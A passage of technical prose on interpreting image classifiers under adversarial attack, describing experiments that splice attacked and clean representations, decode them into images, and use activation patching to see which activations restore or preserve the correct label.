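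Finally, the researchers could change the representation directly by combining the attacked $h_u$ with the clean $h_n$ at the final layer and decoding the result. The label would still be "airplane", because the logits depend only on $h_u$. If the decoded image showed a dog, the decoder would be using information from directions the head ignores. An image of an airplane would mean that changing $h_u$ is enough to change the picture. Such combinations may differ from the representations the decoder was trained on, so the researchers would also need to test the same exchange between two ordinary photographs.

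In earlier layers, the effect on the label is also informative. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide written for language models, explains that copying clean activations into the attacked run shows which of them are sufficient to restore the correct answer, while copying attacked activations into the clean run shows which ones must stay intact to preserve it. Suppose an attack changes a network's label for a dog image to airplane. If restoring a small set of clean activations corrects the label, but the reconstruction shows a dog both before and after, the error was not due to the absence of the dog visible in the reconstruction. If restoring the same set changes both the label and the reconstruction from airplane to dog, the reconstruction reflects a change that the network's answer depends on.
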